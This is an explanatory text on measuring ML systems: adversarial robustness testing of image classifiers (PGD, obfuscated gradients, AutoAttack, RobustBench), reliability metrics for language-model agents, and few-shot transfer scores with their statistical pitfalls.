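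The tester must first state which changes are allowed. For the small images of CIFAR-10, the usual rule is that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers chose this limit because changes this small should not alter the correct label.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Under the rule each number can take up to 17 values, so one image has up to about 10^3,780 allowed versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Testers therefore search for failing versions, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD):

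1. Start from the original image or a random allowed version of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's error. For each colour value, this gives the direction in which a small change would increase the error.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has passed the limit back to it.
5. Repeat until the network answers wrongly or the budget of steps runs out.

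### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right. One attack finds altered versions of 300 of them that the classifier gets wrong, and a second attack does so for 150 more. That leaves 450 images, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. It could be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the 450.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image can make the classifier wrong, so the share of images with certificates is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One simple method computes the range of values that each layer could output while the pixels vary within the limit. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so many safe images get no certificate. If the classifier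 stays correct under attack on 450 of 1,000 images and the method certifies 300 of those 450, robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%.

| Result for the image | Images | Counts as correct in the lower bound | Counts as correct in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when unaltered | 100 | no | no |
| An attack found a failing version | 450 | no | no |
| No attack worked, but no certificate | 150 | no | yes |
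| Certified | 300 | yes | yes |

The tester has to combine attacks image by image. If the second attack would have broken 350 images by itself, accuracy would be 60% under the first attack alone and 55% under the second alone. The average is 57.5%, but the model classifies only 45% of the images correctly under both attacks.

The two bounds can be close. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a certified lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64%, though its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues write that certified lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy for networks not trained for certification. The leaderboard therefore ranks networks by the upper bound.

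### Defences that made the search fail

When an attack finds nothing, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. The researchers got round six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each defence's stated limits.

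The defences had spoiled the gradient in three ways. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Athalye and colleagues ran that step unchanged but used a smooth approximation of it when they computed the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random, so the gradient differed on every run, and they averaged it over many runs to get a usable direction. A third kind passed the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. Athalye and colleagues avoided the chain by rewriting the search in terms of other variables. Adversarial training, which doesn't depend on spoiling the gradient, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

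A defence can make the search fail without changing any of the network's answers. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 5 higher than its score for the only other class. The usual formula turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, and the gradient of the usual error measure is proportional to the remaining 0.7%. If the developer multiplies all the network's scores by 100, every decision stays the same, but the remainder shrinks to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer at ordinary precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so measured robust accuracy can rise almost to ordinary accuracy even though true robust accuracy has not changed.

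Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published network with 81.3% ordinary accuracy. A search using the usual error measure reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a wider set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Any robustness score based on searching for failures can rise because failures have become rarer or because they have become harder to find, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. This includes scores from searches for failures in language models.

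Developers can cause the obstruction unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers for ballot images and allowed changes of any size. Such an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. One attack still left a network with 16% robust accuracy, so the search must have been failing.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. By 2020, researchers proposing new defences nearly always tested them this way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, using existing techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that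 adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, so that anyone could run it without adjusting it. The attacks run in turn, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One measures progress by a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs, so it can work even when the gradient is unreliable.

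AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published deterministic networks. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The variety of attacks in AutoAttack mattered, since one network had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep the results reliable, it excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input. It also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should not do better with less information. This rule was prompted by a network whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4%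 under Square Attack with 30 random starts.

A fixed suite of attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack finds, so RobustBench also publishes the lowest figure from any valid attack. The next table uses both figures for four networks, each made by adding a component to an already robust network. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals.

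| Added component | Robust accuracy before | After, by AutoAttack | After, by the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 (similar images, 100 classes) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the modified network did slightly worse than the original under a better attack. These mistakes can persist in later work. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, using its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%.

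### Testing the attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failing search:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack that uses only the outputs does better than one with full access to the network.
- Changes of unlimited size do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient-based search missed.
- A larger limit does not lead to more failures.

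Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list of signs is incomplete, so a defence that shows none of them may still be obstructing the search.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct check, in which the tester plants a failure and sees whether the attack finds it. The tester keeps all of the network except its last layer. For each test image, they sample some versions well inside the limit and some exactly at it, then train a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. The sampled versions at the limit now get a different answer from the original image, so there are failures for the attack to find. If it finds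 none, it is too weak for its result on the real network to be believed. The attacks originally used to test eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check. A failed check means that a defence's developers haven't shown it to be strong, though it may still be.

The planted-failure test would have raised doubts about a 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a network's judgments of an image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the original attack passed the test only 60% of the time. AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then attacked a simplified copy, averaged over the defence's random steps and searched for longer, which reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. They used only 100 images, but the margin of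 error of about 6 points is much smaller than the 51-point drop.

In the first version of their report, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured the size limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, discovered the error. An attack that exceeds the allowed change can make a defence look weaker than it is, so the resulting score is no longer an upper bound on robustness. Zhang and colleagues now save every altered image and check it with a separate program. Anyone can repeat this check to verify a claimed failure, but a claim of robustness can be checked this way only if it comes with a certificate.

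*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each image before classifying it. Adaptive attacks defeated one defence, but those that rebuilt the images most realistically lost little accuracy.

### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench remains the most widely used leaderboard of its kind, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and the top network has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and at most 73.71% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy on its CIFAR-100 list is 42.66%. For ImageNet, where the limit is 4 steps instead of 8, Bunzel counts 30 networks with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%.

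A difference of a few points between entries may depend on the attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network scored higher than another under a 100-step PGD attack (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%). A higher rank is also weak evidence for a better training method because entries differ in network design, training budget and use of artificial images, as *FastAT Benchmark* notes.

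Making a network robust can also lower its accuracy on unaltered images, a loss the leaderboard does not show. Bunzel found that robust networks were less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same design, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top CIFAR-10 network, using 300 million artificial images. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robust accuracy grows with network size and with the amount and quality of data. Their fitted curves for robust accuracy level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, even with unlimited data.

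In a small study, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed about a tenth of the images so much that their original labels no longer fit. The limit of 8 steps is therefore too loose for some images. A network that gives a sensible answer for one of these is marked wrong, so 100% is not a reasonable goal under these rules.

### Whether small pixel changes are the right ones

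The limit can also be too tight. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes many colour values by far more than 8 steps. More than fifty papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that these standard rules describe few real attackers. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case.

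Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or add a border, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that anyone should want a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Bunzel's figures suggest this trade-off is common.

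Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small changes isn't enough for security, but they consider it necessary. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a classifier that fails on small changes is also vulnerable to that attacker. This is a reason to take a low score seriously, but it doesn't answer the point about the stop sign, because a high score gives no protection against someone who knocks the sign over.

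RobustBench also lists uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security, so their argument does not rule out these uses. To learn whether a high score predicts accuracy under other kinds of change, researchers have to measure accuracy under those changes.

A tester who finds pixel limits unrealistic can keep the definition of robust accuracy and choose different changes. Some sets of changes are small enough to test completely, without a search. For example, shifting a picture by up to 3 whole pixels horizontally and vertically gives only 49 versions, including the original. The tester can run a deterministic network on all of them and calculate its exact robust accuracy to these shifts. Spoiling the gradient would not affect the result, because the test doesn't use it.

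## Repeated runs, faults and confidence in agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Most image classifiers give one answer per picture and repeat it on a second run, but an agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a small difference in an early step can change the steps that follow.

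Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, independently, and a single mistake ruins the task, it succeeds only 82% of the time. That success rate doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, or whether it can detect its own failures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve measures to supplement average success. They cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety (how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results). One motivating case is a New York City chatbot that gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

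### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts at ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same seven tasks and always fails the other three. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Users can learn which three tasks to give to a person instead of the steady agent, but they can't do this with the erratic agent because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

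Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency separates the two. If p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs:

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16.

Another measure is the repeated-success rate, which researchers write as pass^k. It is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks:

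pass^k = mean over tasks of pᵏ

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 70% | 17% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 70% | 99.8% |

A programmer who can test each attempt automatically and keep one that works should prefer the erratic agent, but an airline should prefer the steady one because each attempt affects a customer. The tester has to calculate pᵏ for each task before averaging, because raising the overall 70% to the fifth power gives 17% for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one.

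### Estimating consistency from a few runs

A tester has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the standard estimate is:

estimated pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successful runs) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n runs)

This estimate is right on average but very rough for a single task when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on a simulation framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. For k = 8 the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten runs and k = 8, the formula can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A tester therefore needs to do many more than k runs per task or average over many tasks.

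Running each task only a few times makes an agent's outcome consistency look too high. If the true value is C and the tester runs each task K times, the measured value averages C + (1 − C)/K. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 instead of 0.16. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs per task.

In their February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues used a formula with a correction for small samples. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the correction produced a negative value for every task with mixed results, which the researchers then set to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score for that task as one that succeeded three times. After several readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers used the formula above in the final version. Rabanser,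 Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, before the formula was changed. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

More runs cannot replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks drawn independently from a wider population, with N runs of each:

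variance of the average success rate = [variance of p between tasks + (mean of p(1 − p)) ÷ N] ÷ M

With ten tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points for both agents. With 100 runs of each task, it falls to 1.4 points for the erratic agent but stays at 14.5 for the steady one. Repeated runs of the steady agent confirm which of the ten tasks it can do, but give no new information about other tasks.

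Publishing pass^k alone can also mislead. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports the company's own test of 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs, which Toloka describes as roughly a coin flip. But GPT-5.5 reached only about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved when at least one of the five runs succeeds, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on only about 8% of the tasks, which makes it much more like an agent that solves the same tasks every time than one that succeeds at random.

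### How reliability moved compared with accuracy

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one more than the preprint. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026, so they do not include the strongest current ones. The agents worked on two benchmarks:

- GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The study used 165 of them, the benchmark's validation set.
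- τ-bench simulates customers who contact an airline, and an agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the others.

The researchers ran each task five times under normal conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide rare but severe failures.

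They conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on the tracker, with scores averaged over both benchmarks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (least accurate) | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
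| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The difference in scales exaggerates the contrast. Reliability started at 0.69, so it could rise by at most 0.31. In relative terms, the error rate fell by about three quarters, and the gap between reliability and its maximum of 1 shrank by about half.

However, most of the gain in reliability came from predictability, while consistency and robustness each rose by only 0.05. Predictability depends partly on accuracy. The tracker's predictability score is one minus the mean squared difference between an agent's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise with accuracy even if the agent got no better at judging its own work.

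Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently accurate agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect agent would be reliable, but current agents are far from perfect. In *New Paper* they estimate that unattended, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They acknowledge that a linear projection of the current trend would reach full reliability in three years, but they doubt it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one.

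### Why weak agents can look consistent

An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku had 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page.

Accuracy limits how low consistency can go. If a is an agent's average accuracy, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it would have if its success rate were the same on every task. This minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison is how far each agent gets from its minimum towards 1:

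adjusted consistency = (consistency − minimum) ÷ (1 − minimum)

Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.64 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.57, so most of the gap disappears. The steady agent would score 1 on this scale, and the erratic agent would score 0.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. When the smaller model is also very inaccurate, it may be consistent because it fails most tasks on every run. The test settings may also contribute, because the researchers turned off random sampling of words where they could, but reasoning models do not allow this and ran with their default settings.

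Evaluations therefore need to report outcome consistency alongside accuracy, the number of runs per task and pass^k, which is zero for an agent that always fails. High consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas every time.

### Accuracy when tools fail

The fault ratio compares an agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes fail with its accuracy when they work:

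fault ratio = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy)

The fault ratio is an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% has a ratio of 0.90. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.62. But GPT-5.2's normal accuracy was 33.2%, so it still solved about 21% of the tasks with faults. Claude 3 Haiku solved about 13%, or more if the faults raised its accuracy, since the cap would hide any gain.

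The ratio is also noisy for a weak agent. An accuracy of 12.9% on 165 tasks is about 21 successes, so two more failures would lower the ratio by almost 0.1. A weak agent may also solve mainly short tasks, which give faults fewer chances to occur.

The choice of faults matters even more. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but their software then retried the call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. These retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls in which the agent received a fault was therefore:

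0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%

At that rate, an agent has a 6% chance of meeting at least one fault in a task with 3 calls and a 47% chance in a task with 30.

Nine tenths of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections, which an agent can easily recognise. The other tenth were incomplete, malformed or empty replies, which reached the agent in only about one call in 480. The test would therefore rarely have exposed an agent that mistakes an empty reply for "no results found". Thirteen of the 15 agents had a fault ratio of at least 0.97 on GAIA, which is good evidence that they cope with occasional, obvious faults, but weak evidence about how they handle misleading ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults and format changes they tested cover only part of what agents meet in use.

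*ReliabilityBench* (2026) counts changes to a tool's data format as faults, whereas Rabanser and colleagues test format changes separately. The same agent could therefore get different fault ratios in the two tests. A published ratio needs to be reported with the two accuracies it compares, the number of tasks, the types of fault and how often each type reached the agent.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make a broader version of this demand, arguing that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person to review the case. A test that checks only the final state of a database can score both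 cases the opposite way.

### Whether stated confidence predicts success

Users can work around failures more easily if the agent's confidence is lower when it has failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was in its result, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compared every success with every failure:

confidence ranking = pairs in which the success had higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one success and one failure

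Suppose an agent states confidence scores of 90, 80 and 60 for three successes, and 70 and 50 for two failures. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

This measure is the area under the ROC curve, except that the printed formula gives ties no credit, while the usual version gives them half credit. An agent that always states a confidence of 90 would score 0 with the printed formula and 0.5 with the usual version, so testers should say how they count ties.

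Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent that always states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Confidence ranking generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

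Princeton University's pages for *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku* give confidence ranking scores of 0.720, 0.567 and 0.411 on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku's score means that it tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. However, its accuracy was 20.5% on 26 tasks, which left few successes to compare, so its true ranking ability may be no worse than chance.

The score also depends on the mix of tasks. Adding obviously impossible tasks would raise it, even if the agent became no better at judging its ordinary work. Reports therefore need to give it alongside accuracy, calibration and the numbers of successes and failures.

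A user also needs to know how accurate the agent is on the results it is most confident about. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 70% are right, and a company accepts the most confident half and has people check the rest. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the company accepts about 150 errors. If the confident half is 90% accurate, it accepts only 50. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models gained some accuracy from this kind of selection on GAIA. On τ-bench, most did no better than random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

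## Few-shot transfer scores

The measures so far test a system on a task that its developers prepared it for. Generality also covers tasks they did not prepare it for. The usual test is few-shot transfer, in which the tester gives the system a handful of examples of a new task and measures how well it then does:

1. Choose a task that the system's training did not include.
2. Draw k labelled examples at random, usually k for each class. These form the support set.
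3. Let the system use them.
4. Measure its accuracy on other items from the same task, the query set.
5. Repeat with new draws of examples and with other tasks, and average the results.

A system's k-shot score is its average accuracy on new tasks when it gets k examples of each class. In the zero-shot case, it gets only a description of the task or the names of the classes. A "five-way, one-shot" task has five classes with one example of each, so random guessing gets 20% right.

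### Three ways to use the examples

Most systems tested this way were pretrained, meaning they were first trained on a large general dataset. In linear probing, the tester freezes the pretrained network and trains only a simple classifier on top of it. In fine-tuning, the tester trains all the network's weights further. With a language model, the tester can also put the examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

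The choice of adaptation method affects both scores and rankings. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to 19 tasks, using 1,000 examples for each. It averaged 57.3% with linear probing and 65.6% with fine-tuning. A network taken from an image generator beat two others under linear probing but did much worse than both after fine-tuning. A few-shot score therefore describes a model together with an adaptation method, so someone who plans to fine-tune should not choose a model by its linear-probing score.

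### VTAB and Meta-Dataset

The 19 tasks make up VTAB, the benchmark in the study's title. Seven use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight, such as counting objects or estimating distance, concern the structure of a scene. The VTAB score is the plain average of the 19 accuracies. A network trained from scratch on the 1,000 examples averaged 42.1%.

A thousand examples is more than a handful, and the number per class depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a thousand examples is about ten per class, while a task with two classes would have about 500 per class.

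*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that generates many small tasks. For each task, the software picks one of ten image datasets, then usually 5 to 50 of its classes, then up to 500 support images, divided unevenly among the classes. Two of the datasets are not used in training, and the other eight each reserve some classes for testing. The reported accuracy for a dataset is the average over 600 such tasks.

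No method was best at every number of examples. Prototypical networks, which average the examples of each class and assign a new picture to the nearest average, did well with very few examples but levelled off early. Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier started lower but gained more from additional examples. Scores at a single number of examples would not have shown this difference.

### Why one score mixes knowledge with learning

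Suppose two models take the same test with no examples and then with ten.

| | No examples | Ten examples | Points gained | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 10 | 25% |
| Model B | 20% | 68% | 48 | 60% |

A is the better choice for someone who has ten examples and needs correct answers. But A could already achieve most of its score without any examples, and B improved far more after seeing them. Comparing only the ten-shot scores would make the two models look about equally good at learning the task.

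A learning curve shows where each model starts, how fast it improves and whether it has levelled off. To make one, the tester plots accuracy at, say, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 examples. If model B is still improving at ten examples and model A is not, B may be the better choice for someone with fifty. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend publishing such plots beside the main table.

### Flaws of gain scores

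The last column of the table is the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

The measure comes from physics teaching, where Richard Hake popularised it in 1998 to compare courses whose students started at different levels. A gain of the same number of points counts for more when the starting score is high, because fewer errors remain. Losses are scaled the same way, so a fall from 90% to 80% counts as −100%.

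Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined the scores of 4,551 students and found that normalised gain favours groups that start with high scores. They also cite a study in which men seemed to learn more than women by this measure but not by any other. Their alternative, Cohen's d, divides the gain by the standard deviation of the students' scores. This is hard to apply to a single model because there is no class of students from which to calculate the standard deviation.

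A second problem is that noise can look like learning. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% and learns nothing from the examples. On 100 items its measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily score 45% before the examples and 50% after them. A tester who ranks thirty such models by gain will tend to put those with the unluckiest first scores at the top. *Limitations of the pre-post design* explains this effect, regression to the mean, for patients selected for their poor first scores.

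The same thing can distort a learning curve. A lucky score at five examples makes a model seem to learn quickly up to that point and then stall. *gain scores and regression fallacy* (2022) makes a similar point about schoolchildren, whose unusually large gains during the school year may be followed by an apparent summer loss for purely statistical reasons.

Nissen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Furby's old warning that people who ask about gains would usually do better to ask a different question. For few-shot tests, one option is to compare only models with similar zero-shot accuracy. Otherwise, the tester should publish both the zero-shot and few-shot scores, with their margins of error, and treat the gain as a summary of them.

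### Tests for models of 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of language models mostly either put the new material in the prompt or let the model build up experience over a series of problems. The models in the three tests below are no longer the strongest, so the test designs matter more than the scores.

*EvaLearn* (2025) contains 182 sequences of seven related problems. Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier ones, its own solutions and feedback on them. The benchmark reports accuracy at each position in the sequence and the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values. It also compares accuracy over the whole sequence with accuracy when the model solves each problem on its own.

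Five of nine models did better with the feedback and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. The two scored almost the same without experience, so an ordinary test would not have shown this difference. The sequence score also understates any benefit, because the first of the seven problems has no earlier ones to learn from.

The slope also depends on whether the later problems happen to be harder, so it is less informative than it looks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running each system on every problem twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. In one of its six domains, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and earns more for using fewer. A system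 that remembers what the tables contain should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the tables change, so the system also has to discard outdated information.

The two reported scores are reward, which compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without memory, and gain, which compares each system with itself without memory. Both use the normalised formula and are averaged over the six domains.

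| System | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in the prompt | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in the prompt | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, keeping its own notes | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping its own notes | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |

The last two rows resemble models A and B. GPT-5.4 with notes has the higher reward, though the margins of error overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes has more than twice the gain.

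The learning curves show how the gains arose, which neither average does. On sales forecasting, the best system improved by the third problem and stayed ahead of its memoryless version. On the database questions, much of its gain arose because the memoryless version often scored zero, not because the version with memory kept improving. Both patterns produce a positive gain, but only the first clearly shows improvement with practice.

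*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test of whether models can use new material in a text they are given. Experts wrote 500 long texts containing such material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of an invented product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. In a check without the texts, the solve rate was below 1%, so prior knowledge explains very little of the score.

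The texts in CL-bench mostly state what the model has to do. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the tasks' requirements to their sources and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and 2.0% from implicit examples. CL-bench therefore mainly measures whether a model can find rules in a long text and apply them, whereas in a classical few-shot test the model has to work out a rule from examples. The CL-bench tasks that do require this, such as finding a law in experimental data, belong to the benchmark's hardest category, where models solved 11.8% of tasks on average.

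*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A test that gives a system a finished history shows whether the system can remember and use it. To show that the system learned during the test, the tester needs to give it feedback that could improve its later behaviour and compare the result with a matched run without feedback.

### Overlap with the pretraining data

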